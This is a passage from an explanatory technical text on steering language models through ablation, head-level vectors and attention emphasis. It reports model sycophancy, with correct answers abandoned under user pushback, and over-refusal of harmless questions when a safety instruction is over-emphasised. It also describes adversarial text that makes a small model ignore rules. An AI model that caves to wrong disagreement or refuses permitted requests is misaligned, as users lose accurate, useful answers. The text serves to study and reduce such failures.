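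The same thing happens in larger models and on other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit (the score before the final softmax) of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the model react.

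The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers should also be impaired by the missing input. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on 15 other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. The compensation was only partial on average, so the name "Hydra effect" is a slight exaggeration.

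Rushing and Nanda extended the test to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the drop in the logit is only two-fifths of the head's contribution.

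Much of this self-repair may come from later components that no longer counteract the head once it is ablated. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, although nothing has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to a few MLP neurons that counteract the head in this way. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined.

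Normalisation can produce the same result without any neuron reacting. If S is the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, and no later component changes its output, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, the correct token's logit is 15, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in the scaling factor offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough figure because self-repair varies so much from token to token. On some tokens, the model predicts better without the head.

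Layers also counteract each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next layer may therefore partly undo a head's output, and ablating the head would weaken that correction too. This can't explain all self-repair, since GPT-2 shows self-repair but lacks this pattern.

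### Reading a small effect

If ablating a head barely changes the right answer's logit, the head may have nothing to do with the behaviour. But a backup head may have replaced it, which the user can test by ablating the two together. If the joint loss is much larger than the sum of the separate losses, each head was compensating for the other. Normalisation may also have hidden the loss, which the user can check by holding the scaling factor at its unedited value. Or the head may matter greatly on a few tokens and not at all on the rest, so that its average effect is close to zero. Rushing and Nanda found that direct effects are concentrated in this way, so they looked at the top 2 per cent of tokens for each head.

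Ablation can help find important heads despite self-repair. Importance varies so widely between heads that the largest contributors usually stand out even when the model compensates for much of their loss. Users are more likely to misjudge heads of borderline importance.

The total effect is the relevant measure for changing behaviour. If ablating a head leaves the behaviour intact, that head is a poor target, however large its direct effect. The user could also ablate the backup heads, but each additional ablation removes more unrelated functions.

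### Ablation as a control

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, tested whether ablation could remove a persona and also measured other abilities. They used system prompts to make Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B act out six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and defeatist. They then looked for the heads whose outputs shifted most in the persona's direction, compared with their outputs under a neutral prompt. In each model, the same three heads in a single layer ranked highest for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

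Zeroing the three heads in layer 20 of Qwen, and then the strongest heads in layers 15 and 19, made the persona fade quickly even though the system prompt still specified it. Ablating random heads, or high-scoring heads in two other layers, did not have this effect. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable throughout. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, held up as the heads in layers 20 and 15 were removed, but the paper doesn't claim the same for layer 19. Llama showed no loss on any of the three measures.

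This is good evidence that the heads can be removed without general damage, especially because zeroing is the harshest replacement. The targeting is much weaker. The same three heads serve all six personas, so a user who zeroes them to suppress malice should expect to lose humour and enthusiasm as well. None of the three side-effect measures would detect that loss, since a multiple-choice benchmark can't show whether a model can still write something funny.

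Other heads combine functions too. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of Gemma-3-4B by how well their outputs predict whether the model will give in to a user who wrongly disagrees. About a third of the top 32 were also heads that earlier work had linked to truthful answers. Zeroing one of these shared heads would remove both signals, whereas changing its output in one direction could in principle affect only one of them.

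### Adding a vector to a head's output

The milder method keeps the head's output and adds a fixed vector to it. Genadi and colleagues find the vector with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on a head's outputs to separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers. The probe's weights w give a direction, and the head's output o becomes

o′ = o + ασ · w/‖w‖

where σ is a scaling factor and α is the strength, negative here to steer away from sycophancy. Izawa and colleagues use the average difference between outputs under the persona prompt and under the neutral prompt, the same recipe that Panickssery and colleagues applied to the residual stream.

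In models such as Llama, adding a vector to a head's output is a restricted form of residual-stream steering. The vector reaches the residual stream with the rest of the head's output, but only in directions the head can write to. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, so three heads can reach at most 3/32, or about 9 per cent, of the residual stream's dimensions. A vector from those heads leaves out any differences between the two sets of examples that lie in the other 91 per cent. If head steering has fewer side effects, this is the most likely reason.

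Adding a vector to a head's output doesn't change that head's own attention weights, because the vector is added after the head has attended. Genadi and colleagues found that the heads most predictive of sycophancy attend mainly to the user's disagreement and to the model's apology. They suggest that steering works by reducing the attention to those passages. However, the added vector can alter attention only in later layers, and they did not measure attention there.

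### Head, MLP and residual steering against sycophancy

Genadi and colleagues compared the three locations on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answers a question, the user says the answer doesn't seem right and asks if the model is sure, and the model answers again. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that become incorrect. GPT-4o judged whether answers were correct. Figures in the table are percentages.

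| Intervention | Sycophancy rate, Gemma-3-4B | Sycophancy rate, Llama-3.2-3B | Second answer correct, Gemma | Second answer correct, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Probe direction in heads | 34.4 | 25.0 | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| Probe direction in MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 | 39.6 | 39.8 |
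| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 | 46.9 | 39.0 |

Head steering has the lowest sycophancy rate in both models. Judging by the results for random directions, about a third of Llama's improvement (9 of 27 points) could come from disturbing the heads in any direction. In Llama, MLP and residual steering surprisingly did only about as well as random vectors, even though probes detected the signal almost perfectly in both places. In Gemma, the best residual probe was 99.6 per cent accurate and the best MLP probe 97.3 per cent. Information that is easy to read at a location can therefore still be hard to use for steering there.

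The Gemma result is weaker than it looks in the table. The percentages match a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the full set, which would mean that the unedited model abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers and the steered model 31 of 90. That difference could easily be chance. Correct second answers rose more, from 70 to 88, but only 8 of the extra 18 were correct answers that the model kept. The other 10 were wrong answers that it corrected when challenged. In Llama, the number of correct answers abandoned fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is too large a drop to be explained by chance.

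Genadi and colleagues chose the number of heads and the steering strength by trying many combinations, which tends to overstate how well the best one works. In an appendix, they tested the chosen settings on a different split of TruthfulQA with another judge model. The share of correct second answers rose from 36.0 to 45.7 per cent in Gemma but only from 36.0 to 39.6 per cent in Llama, so each model's result was stronger in one test than in the other.

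The benefit was also smaller on other questions. On MMLU, head steering lowered Gemma's sycophancy rate from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent and Llama's from 63.9 to 58.8 per cent. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma's rate barely changed (52.4 to 51.5 per cent), while Llama's fell from 53.4 to 46.7 per cent. The system prompt did slightly better than head steering for Llama on MMLU, lowering the rate to 58.3 per cent.

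Head steering barely affected the accuracy of the first answer, changing it by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama. Steering four MLP layers at once lowered Llama's first-answer accuracy from 51.8 to 41.5 per cent, and MLP steering often produced repetitive or meaningless text. Genadi and colleagues also found that KL divergence from the unedited model grew with the strength of head steering, but this doesn't show whether the output got worse. They did not score fluency or instruction-following, so their claim that head steering preserves response quality rests mainly on short factual answers.

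### Coherence under persona steering

Izawa and colleagues tested coherence directly and found that steering can make a model's text incoherent while barely changing its first-answer accuracy. They first steered the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B towards a humorous persona that the system prompt already requested. Asked how to recycle household items, the unsteered model gave a joking but usable list that scored 78 out of 100 for coherence. The score fell to 46 at a steering strength of 1.0 and to 2 at 2.0, where the answer was reduced to strings of the word "like". For five of the six personas, MMLU scores changed by no more than half a per cent, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

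They then compared steering at several locations, either adding a persona to a neutral prompt or suppressing one that the prompt requested. At each location they varied the steering strength and recorded how far they could shift the persona while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Head steering performed best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The table shows four examples, using the more conservative of their two scores, where higher is better.

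| Location of the added vector | Suppressing sycophancy, Qwen | Suppressing sycophancy, Llama | Adding humour, Qwen | Adding hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 73.2 | 42.2 | 10.7 | 27.3 |
| Residual stream after attention | 83.8 | 52.6 | 12.4 | 33.0 |
| Whole attention output | 80.6 | 58.2 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| Three style heads | 90.1 | 90.6 | 40.8 | 25.6 |

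The middle two rows intervene at the same place in practice, since adding a fixed vector just before or just after the attention output joins the residual stream gives the same sum. They differ because Izawa and colleagues computed a separate vector for each. The comparison is therefore mostly between the two vectors, and it supports the idea that a vector from the whole residual stream includes differences that have little to do with the persona.

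The advantage is clearest for suppression, where steering the three heads had the better conservative score in all 12 cases. It is less consistent when adding a persona. Head steering had lower perplexity in most of those cases, but residual steering sometimes preserved MMLU and IFEval scores better, particularly for the harmful personas. Steering the heads took strengths of up to 14, compared with 10 elsewhere. Strengths are therefore not comparable between locations, and a fair comparison has to match the size of the behavioural change.

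Two features of the set-up may favour the heads. First, Izawa and colleagues chose the layer from tests on attention and MLP outputs, which led them to layer 14 for Llama. Their earlier residual-stream tests had used layer 16, and residual steering might have done better at its own best layer. Second, the coherence scores come from GPT-4.1-mini. Human readers agreed with it 92 per cent of the time, but on pairs in which one answer scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. This agreement confirms that the judge can recognise a collapse, but it is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy near 80, the threshold on which the comparison depends.

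Larger models may not have such a convenient set of heads. Izawa and colleagues found style heads spread over several layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the most effective layer in the Qwen model differed between personas. Anyone steering a model that size would have to search more layers and might need a different set of heads for each persona.

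## Giving a marked span more attention

Attention emphasis changes only how much weight a marked span receives, without hiding any tokens or turning off any heads. Three published methods, PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost, use different rules to do this, and the same head can end up with very different weights under each.

### The three rules

PASTA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, edits a selected set of heads. Each selected head first computes its attention weights as usual. PASTA then multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by a small number α and divides the row by its new sum, so that the weights add up to one again. A span that held mass ψ now holds

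ψ′ = ψ / (ψ + α(1 − ψ))

Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.01, which shrinks attention to everything outside the span a hundredfold. This is equivalent to multiplying attention to the span by 100, but they chose shrinking because it can be more numerically stable. They advise against setting α to zero, which would hide the rest of the prompt from the selected heads, as a knockout does.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, proposed a rule that depends on how much attention the span already has. Their method, SpotLight, works on every head in every layer. If a row's ψ is below a target u, SpotLight adds log(u/ψ) to the logits of the marked tokens and recomputes the softmax. It leaves all other rows unchanged.

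InstABoost, the simplest of the three methods, adds the same constant B to the attention logits of the instruction tokens in every head and layer, regardless of how much attention they already receive. Guardieiro and colleagues usually give the strength as the multiplier M = e^B.

The table applies the rules to two heads, one where the span holds a mass of 0.10 and one where it holds 0.02.

| Rule | Multiplier at 0.10 | New mass | Multiplier at 0.02 | New mass |
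|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 100 | 0.92 | 100 | 0.67 |
| InstABoost, M = 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 5 | 0.09 |
| SpotLight, target 0.30 | 3 | 0.25 | 15 | 0.23 |
| SpotLight, target 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.09 |

PASTA has by far the strongest effect at these settings. In the invented row for Mary's prompt, it would reduce the weight on "doctor" from 0.25 to 0.02 and the weight on the attention sink from 0.50 to 0.05. InstABoost would leave "doctor" at 0.18, and SpotLight with a target of 0.30 would leave it at 0.21.

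The difference in strength probably explains why the two papers' results differ on how many heads to steer. Zhang and colleagues found that applying PASTA to all heads made JSON formatting worse than it was without steering. Venkateswaran and Contractor got their best results from steering all heads, but with a target of 0.10, which means a head is not changed if it already gives the span at least a tenth of its attention.

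Unlike SpotLight, InstABoost also preserves differences between heads. The head that attended more to the span still attends about four times as much as the other (0.36 against 0.09). SpotLight with a target of 0.30 makes the two nearly equal (0.25 against 0.23).

### Why SpotLight misses its target

The table shows SpotLight ending at 0.25 and 0.23 with a target of 0.30. Multiplying the span's weights by u/ψ does bring their sum to u, but the other weights still sum to 1 − ψ, so the row now sums to 1 + u − ψ. After renormalisation the span holds

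ψ′ = u / (1 + u − ψ)

Venkateswaran and Contractor derive this formula in an appendix and state that the new mass lies between u/(1 + u) and u. At their usual target of u = 0.10, the span gets at least 0.091, so the shortfall is trivial. The shortfall grows with the target. With u = 0.50, a span that starts at 0.02 ends at 0.34, and no target below 1 can give that span much more than half of the row's attention.

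"Target" is therefore a slightly misleading name for SpotLight's setting, and a user who reports "30 per cent of attention on the instruction" without measuring it is overstating the share. The bias that He and colleagues use does give the span the chosen share. For a target of 0.30, it multiplies the span's weights before normalisation by 3.9 in the first head and 21 in the second, while SpotLight multiplies them by 3 and 15.

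### Adding before and after the softmax

Zhang and colleagues warn against adding a constant to the attention scores of the marked tokens, using "scores" to mean the weights after the softmax. The warning doesn't apply to InstABoost, which adds its constant before the softmax.

In Mary's row, "json" has a weight of 0.06 and "format" has 0.04. Suppose a user adds 0.50 to both weights after the softmax. They become 0.56 and 0.54, and the row sums to 2, so renormalising reduces them to 0.28 and 0.27. The span now holds 0.55 of the attention, but "json" has only about 4% more weight than "format", down from 50% more. A token in the span with an original weight of zero would now get about as much weight as the most relevant one.

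To give the span the same total weight of 0.55 by adding before the softmax, the user would add log 11, or 2.40, to both logits. The weights become 0.33 and 0.22, so "json" keeps one and a half times the weight of "format". The tokens outside the span lose the same amount of weight in both cases. Adding after the softmax therefore has no advantage to offset the loss of distinctions within the span, which Zhang and colleagues expect to harm the output.

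In a related comparison, Venkateswaran and Contractor tested their logit bias against a version that scales the attention weights after the softmax to match the target. The second version got much worse as the target rose, which they attribute to sharp changes in how attention is allocated. This result is harder to interpret because scaling and renormalising the weights is the same kind of edit as adding a logit bias. If the second version did renormalise, it may have done worse because it reached its target while the logit bias fell short, so it changed attention more at the same setting.

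### PASTA's results on two older models

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA in 2023 on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. Neither had been trained to follow instructions, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. There were four tasks, each with 5,000 test examples:

- In JSON formatting, the task in Mary's prompt, the researchers marked the instruction.
- In pronoun changing, it had to replace "she" and "he" with "they", and they again marked the instruction.
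- In BiasBios, it had to name a person's occupation from a biography, and they marked the first sentence, which mentions it.
- In CounterFact, the prompt gave an old fact and a new one that replaced it, and they marked the new one.

The baselines were the plain and marked prompts described earlier, along with few-shot prompting, which adds three worked examples. For PASTA's main results, Zhang and colleagues selected heads using 1,000 training examples from each of the four tasks. The figures below are percentages.

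| Measure | LLaMA, plain | LLaMA, few-shot | LLaMA, PASTA | GPT-J, plain | GPT-J, few-shot | GPT-J, PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.00 | 84.85 | 96.64 | 28.83 | 84.15 | 91.50 |
| Valid JSON, right occupation | 54.94 | 73.58 | 85.09 | 25.09 | 72.65 | 18.63 |
| Pronouns changed | 71.84 | 59.06 | 96.42 | 39.88 | 35.77 | 92.96 |
| Occupation in BiasBios | 87.36 | 88.79 | 95.28 | 72.76 | 72.98 | 94.96 |
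| New fact preferred to old | 58.50 | 87.45 | 99.60 | 42.14 | 68.34 | 98.62 |
| Average over tasks | 67.29 | 73.45 | 95.46 | 44.96 | 59.65 | 85.22 |

The paper's best-known result is that LLaMA averaged 95.46 with PASTA, against 73.45 with few-shot prompting. But few-shot prompting is an unstable baseline. On pronoun changing, LLaMA's few-shot accuracy ranged from 44 to 85 per cent depending on the examples in the prompt, and PASTA beat even the best of these.

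The lead was smaller when Zhang and colleagues selected heads without using the evaluated task, with the average falling to 85.89 for LLaMA and 77.80 for GPT-J. These averages are the fairer estimate for a user who has a new kind of instruction and no labelled examples of it.

With PASTA, GPT-J produced more valid JSON but fewer correct answers. The share of outputs that were valid JSON rose from 28.83 to 91.50 per cent, while the share that were valid and named the right occupation fell from 25.09 to 18.63 per cent. Among valid outputs, the share naming the right occupation fell from 87 to 20 per cent. GPT-J's average score still rose because it gives the two JSON measures equal weight, so the JSON task's contribution went from 27 to 55.

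LLaMA had the same problem to a lesser degree when the head selection left out the JSON task. Valid JSON rose from 60.00 to 88.16 per cent, but correct content fell from 54.94 to 49.08. Checking only for valid JSON would have shown a large improvement in both cases.

The loss could be avoided by choosing heads on the JSON task alone. GPT-J then produced valid JSON 85.71 per cent of the time and the right occupation 79.39 per cent of the time. The result also depended on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues moved the instruction in front of the biography and rephrased it slightly, PASTA raised GPT-J's correct content from 50.3 to 68.1 per cent with the same general method of head selection.

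### SpotLight's results on newer models

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all with a target of 0.10. Their main test was IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. On average across the models, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 43 to 51 per cent. On ManyIFEval, which gives ten instructions per prompt, it rose from 17 to 23 per cent. The paper's headline gain of 26 per cent is relative; the gains in percentage points are about 8 and 6.

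PASTA scored only 44 per cent on IFEval and 18 per cent on ManyIFEval, so its large advantage from 2023 did not carry over to these models and instructions.

SpotLight improved every model on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that it is reliable. But the baseline scores are a little odd. Without steering, Qwen2.5-72B followed every instruction on 49 per cent of IFEval prompts, and the 3B version did so on 42 per cent. Such a small gap between models of very different sizes suggests that something in the set-up lowered the scores. The cause may be the prompts, which another model had rewritten to list the instructions separately. If so, part of SpotLight's gain may come from fixing a problem that other prompts don't have.

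SpotLight also helped in longer conversations. Over five turns with the instructions given only at the start, accuracy fell by 18.2 per cent on average without steering and by 9.3 per cent with it. In a separate comparison without steering, repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the fall from about 20 per cent to about 5. Combining repetition with SpotLight improved accuracy further.

On ComplexBench, which combines writing, role-play and reasoning tasks with various constraints, SpotLight helped most with output formats and templates. It brought no improvement on constraints such as being helpful or supportive. Venkateswaran and Contractor suggest that these depend more on the model's abilities than on how much it attends to the request.

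To check SpotLight for side effects, the researchers used a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, to compare steered and unsteered responses. The steered response scored higher in 49 to 58 per cent of comparisons on the three instruction-following benchmarks checked this way. That rules out a general collapse in quality, but the scores may also reflect how well a response follows the instruction, which could hide a modest loss elsewhere. Generation took 3 to 33 per cent longer with SpotLight, which also prevents some caching optimisations and so increases memory use.

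### Boosting as a contest between rules

Guardieiro and colleagues offer a theory of why boosting works and when it should fail. It builds on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that treats a model's inference as applying if-then rules. In this framework, the model tracks which facts are true. When a rule's "if" part is true, attention marks its "then" part as true as well.

Some rules come from the instruction, for example "if the answer is an occupation, write it as JSON". All others are competing rules, including useful ones such as "if the biography calls Mary a doctor, her occupation is doctor". Suppose m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step. Without a boost, each receives a weight of 1/(m + k). With a boost of B, the weights become

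- e^B / (me^B + k) for each instruction rule
- 1 / (me^B + k) for each competing rule

The model multiplies these weights by a fixed number μ. A fact becomes true if its total is at least 2/3 and remains false if the total is at most 1/3. The theory guarantees neither outcome for totals between 1/3 and 2/3.

The first result is that an instruction becomes harder to override. A competing rule that tries to erase a true fact, or to insert an unsupported one, now needs to be stronger by a factor of

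(me^B + k) / (m + k)

The factor is 14/10, or 1.4, with one instruction rule, nine competing rules and a multiplier of 5. With the same multiplier, it is 3 for five rules of each kind and only 1.04 for one instruction rule among a hundred. The paper's claim that boosting makes overriding "exponentially harder" is true only when instruction rules make up a substantial share of those that apply. Guardieiro and colleagues point out that the number of competing rules grows as the model writes, because each earlier state counts as one, so by their formula a constant boost protects the instruction less as the answer gets longer.

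The second result predicts over-focus, in which the emphasised instruction crowds out content that the answer needs. A harmless competing rule contributes μ/(me^B + k), which falls as the boost grows. Take μ = 8, with one instruction rule and nine competing rules:

| Multiplier | Contribution of one useful competing rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | the fact becomes true |
| 5 | 0.57 | no guarantee |
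| 19 | 0.29 | the fact stays false |

At a multiplier of 19, the model would never derive that Mary is a doctor, but the JSON rule, with a contribution of 5.4, would still apply easily. The model would output well-formed JSON with the wrong occupation or none, much like GPT-J's results under PASTA.

These results hold for a simplified reasoner whose assumptions are far from a real language model. The theory assumes that all rules that apply have exactly the same logit and that all others have a much lower one. Real tokens within a span have unequal logits, and about half of an attention row may go to an attention sink that expresses no rule. The theory also covers only a single attention step, whereas a language model has hundreds of heads, with MLPs between layers. Nobody can count m and k in an ordinary prompt, so users can't choose B from the formulas.

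Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a small model that had learned to solve synthetic logic problems. They appended text designed to make the model forget a fact or ignore a rule, and repeated that text until the model did so. Larger boosts required more repetitions, as predicted. Accuracy on normal inputs fell from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent at B = 2.5, a multiplier of about 12. The experiment supports the prediction about overriding, but it barely tests the prediction about over-focus because the loss of accuracy was so small.

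Their explanation of why SpotLight over-focuses has a gap. They prove that a high target can stop useful facts from becoming true, but the proof assumes that the span's mass reaches at least the target. Under SpotLight's formula, the mass stays below the target whenever the method intervenes. The argument could be restated with the mass the span actually reaches, but useful facts would then survive at some targets where they fail under the current argument.

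### Over-focus in practice

Whether or not the proof holds, SpotLight can cause over-focus. Guardieiro and colleagues instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer as if it felt sad, then asked how it defined art. With SpotLight's target set to 0.20, the response included a sigh and called art a reflection of human experience. With a target of 0.40, the response only expressed deep sadness and never mentioned art. InstABoost with a multiplier of 19 still produced a sad answer about art, though its fluency score dropped from 2 to 1 out of 2. The researchers searched targets from 0.10 to 0.30 for their main comparison, so the example at 0.40 shows the effect of too strong a setting rather than SpotLight's normal behavior.

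A difference in average strength doesn't easily explain the contrast. In a head where the instruction already holds 0.10 of the attention, InstABoost's multiplier of 19 raises that share to 0.68, while SpotLight raises it to 0.31. In a head where the share starts at 0.001, InstABoost raises it to 0.02 and SpotLight raises it to 0.29. Such heads may have other functions, such as copying the topic of the question, and SpotLight diverts more than a quarter of their attention. This diversion seems a more plausible cause than the total attention on the instruction, although neither paper tests it directly.

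When the marked span is a safety instruction, over-focus can make a model refuse harmless questions. Venkateswaran and Contractor used a system prompt that told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to questions about a list of forbidden topics. They tested it on WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. At a target of 0.10, SpotLight increased correct refusals by 6.2 per cent on average and answers to harmless questions by about 2 per cent, although Mistral 7B and Llama 70B answered slightly fewer harmless questions. As the target rose, the models refused more harmful requests but also clearly more harmless ones. Under PASTA, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B refused every harmless question.

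In each of these cases, the measure the instruction directly targets keeps improving while the answer gets worse. Users should therefore score content separately from compliance, as in the JSON task. For a refusal rule, the test should include harmless questions that look harmful. For a tone or persona, users should check that the response addresses the question and doesn't echo the wording of the instruction. For example, when Llama under SpotLight was asked whether it would fabricate evidence against a corrupt politician, its answer was that it sought to stop him "as if you were seeking power", a phrase taken from its instruction.

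### Choosing the span

All three rules require the span to be chosen beforehand. In the simplest case, the user marks an instruction, for instance by putting it between tags. This is easy in a system prompt but harder in ordinary requests, where the task and its conditions often share a sentence. Venkateswaran and Contractor had to rewrite the IFEval prompts with a large model, Mixtral-8x22B, before they could mark the instructions.

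The boundaries of the span also matter, especially whether it includes the first token. Suppose the sink at that position holds 0.50 of a row's attention, the instruction 0.10 and the rest 0.40. If the user marks only the instruction, InstABoost with a multiplier of 5 raises it to 0.36. If the span also includes the sink, the instruction reaches only 0.15, while the sink rises to 0.74 and everything else falls to 0.12. SpotLight with a target of 0.30 would do nothing in this second case, because the span already holds 0.60. Guardieiro and colleagues' formula for InstABoost starts at position 0, so anyone implementing it should check what that position contains.

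Marking facts, unlike marking instructions, requires the user to know where the answer is. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two facts from ten paragraphs, SpotLight raised exact-match accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent on average, but Venkateswaran and Contractor had marked the two supporting facts, which the dataset identifies. The BiasBios and CounterFact tests have the same weakness, since Zhang and colleagues marked the sentence or fact that contained the answer. As with irrelevant images, the user could delete the rest instead, but neither paper compares emphasis with deletion. The effect of marking the wrong span is mostly unknown, and Venkateswaran and Contractor leave unimportant and adversarial spans to future work.

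AutoPASTA, a follow-up to PASTA, has the model itself pick out the key sentences in its context and then emphasises them. The result can only be as good as the model's selection, because a wrongly chosen sentence would be emphasised just as strongly as a right one.

For computer code, a separate program can find the relevant parts. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, studied Java programs that they had obfuscated, meaning that they changed names and structure to make the code hard to read without changing what it does. The model had to say whether a statement about a program's output was true or false. Their method, CodeSteer, works as follows:

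1. A code analysis tool maps how values and conditions in the program depend on one another.
2. CodeSteer keeps the parts that both depend on the input and affect the output, along with the conditions that control them. Programmers call such a selection a slice.
3. It turns the slice into a relevance score pₖ for every token k, with higher scores for parts that seem more important. As the answer gets longer, it can mix in a preference for recent tokens.
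4. In about a quarter of the heads in some late layers, it multiplies each attention weight by (pₖ + ε)^β and renormalises. Here β sets the strength and ε is a small constant that keeps every token visible.

The last step is a graded version of the other rules. It adds β log(pₖ + ε) to each logit, so the boost varies by token instead of being the same across the span. CodeSteer applies it only while the model generates its answer, so the model processes the prompt as usual.

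Rong and colleagues tested four models on two benchmarks. Averaged over the eight combinations, first-attempt accuracy was 85.6 per cent on the original programs and 75.5 per cent on the obfuscated ones. Steering raised accuracy on the obfuscated programs to 82.6 per cent, with gains in all eight cases. Telling the model in the prompt to focus on the same parts of the code raised the average only to 76.6 per cent and lowered accuracy in three cases. The paper also reports the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in three attempts, but each question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 87.5 per cent on that measure.

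Prompting and steering gave the model the same information about the code, so steering's gain over prompting comes from how the model received it. The comparison doesn't show that the slice was necessary, because Rong and colleagues do not report a run that emphasised random code tokens. Steering also made the model more likely to write out its reasoning before answering, which could explain part of the improvement.

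CodeSteer didn't improve accuracy on two of the four further kinds of obfuscation that the researchers tried. When they rewrote arithmetic, for instance by replacing a + b with an equivalent bitwise formula, accuracy was 67.2 per cent without steering and 67.1 per cent with it. When they negated conditions and swapped the branches, accuracy was 71.1 per cent without steering and 70.8 per cent with it. These changes make an expression harder to interpret, and more attention to the right expression doesn't help if the model misinterprets it. Automatic selection also depends on the analysis tool, which could process only 152 of 820 longer programs.

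### Emphasis through the output logits

Selective Prompt Anchoring, a method from 2024 for code generation, also lets a user strengthen part of a prompt, and its name makes it easy to mistake for attention steering. It doesn't edit attention weights. It computes the model's next-token logits once with the full prompt, giving z, and once with the chosen text masked, giving z₀. It then uses

z′ = z₀ + ω(z − z₀)

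An ω of 1 gives the normal output, and a larger value amplifies the difference the chosen text makes. If the logit of an opening brace is 3 with the JSON instruction and 1 without it, an ω of 2 raises it to 5. Floro and Benedetto's adjustable cut applies the same arithmetic to the output of single heads.

Selective Prompt Anchoring needs a second run of the model but no access to individual heads. Because it acts on the final scores, the span's attention mass stays the same when the model reads the full prompt, and none of the mass formulas apply. Its results, good or poor, are therefore not evidence about whether raising attention weights works.

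## Editing keys so that fast attention code still works

Emphasis changes a row of attention logits or weights, but most current models run on code that never stores those rows, so editing them often requires switching to slower code. SEKA, a method from 2026, edits the keys before attention starts, so the fast code can run unchanged.

### Why the matrix is missing

For a prompt of N tokens, the attention weights of one head form an N × N matrix. Standard code writes this matrix to the GPU's main memory and reads it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by splitting the keys and values into blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip. For each row of the matrix, the code keeps the output so far and the sum of the exponentials so far. It also keeps the largest logit so far, but only to prevent numerical overflow.

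In the invented row for Mary's prompt, suppose the first block holds the first token along with "doctor" and "nurse", and the second holds "json" and "format". The exponentials sum to 22.5 in the first block and 2.5 in the second. The code averages the values within each block, then combines the two averages with shares of 22.5/25 and 2.5/25, or 0.90 and 0.10. This gives the same result as before without ever holding all five weights in memory at once.

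FlashAttention is therefore exact, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) also states. Its extra memory grows with N instead of N². In a training step of GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, it cut traffic to and from main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

At 4,362 tokens, the attention matrix has 19 million entries per head. With 32 heads, ten prompts at a time and two bytes per entry, a single layer needs about 12 GB. PASTA's usual implementation has to build this matrix because it edits the entries directly. Zeng and colleagues report a slowdown of up to 2.4 times from attention steering.

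### Biases that fast code can accept

Attention steering doesn't always need the full attention matrix, though Zeng and colleagues claim it does, whether the steering acts before or after the softmax. Code that computes attention in blocks can add a constant to the marked logits in each block and still get the correct sums. In practice, the code must accept the constant as an input.

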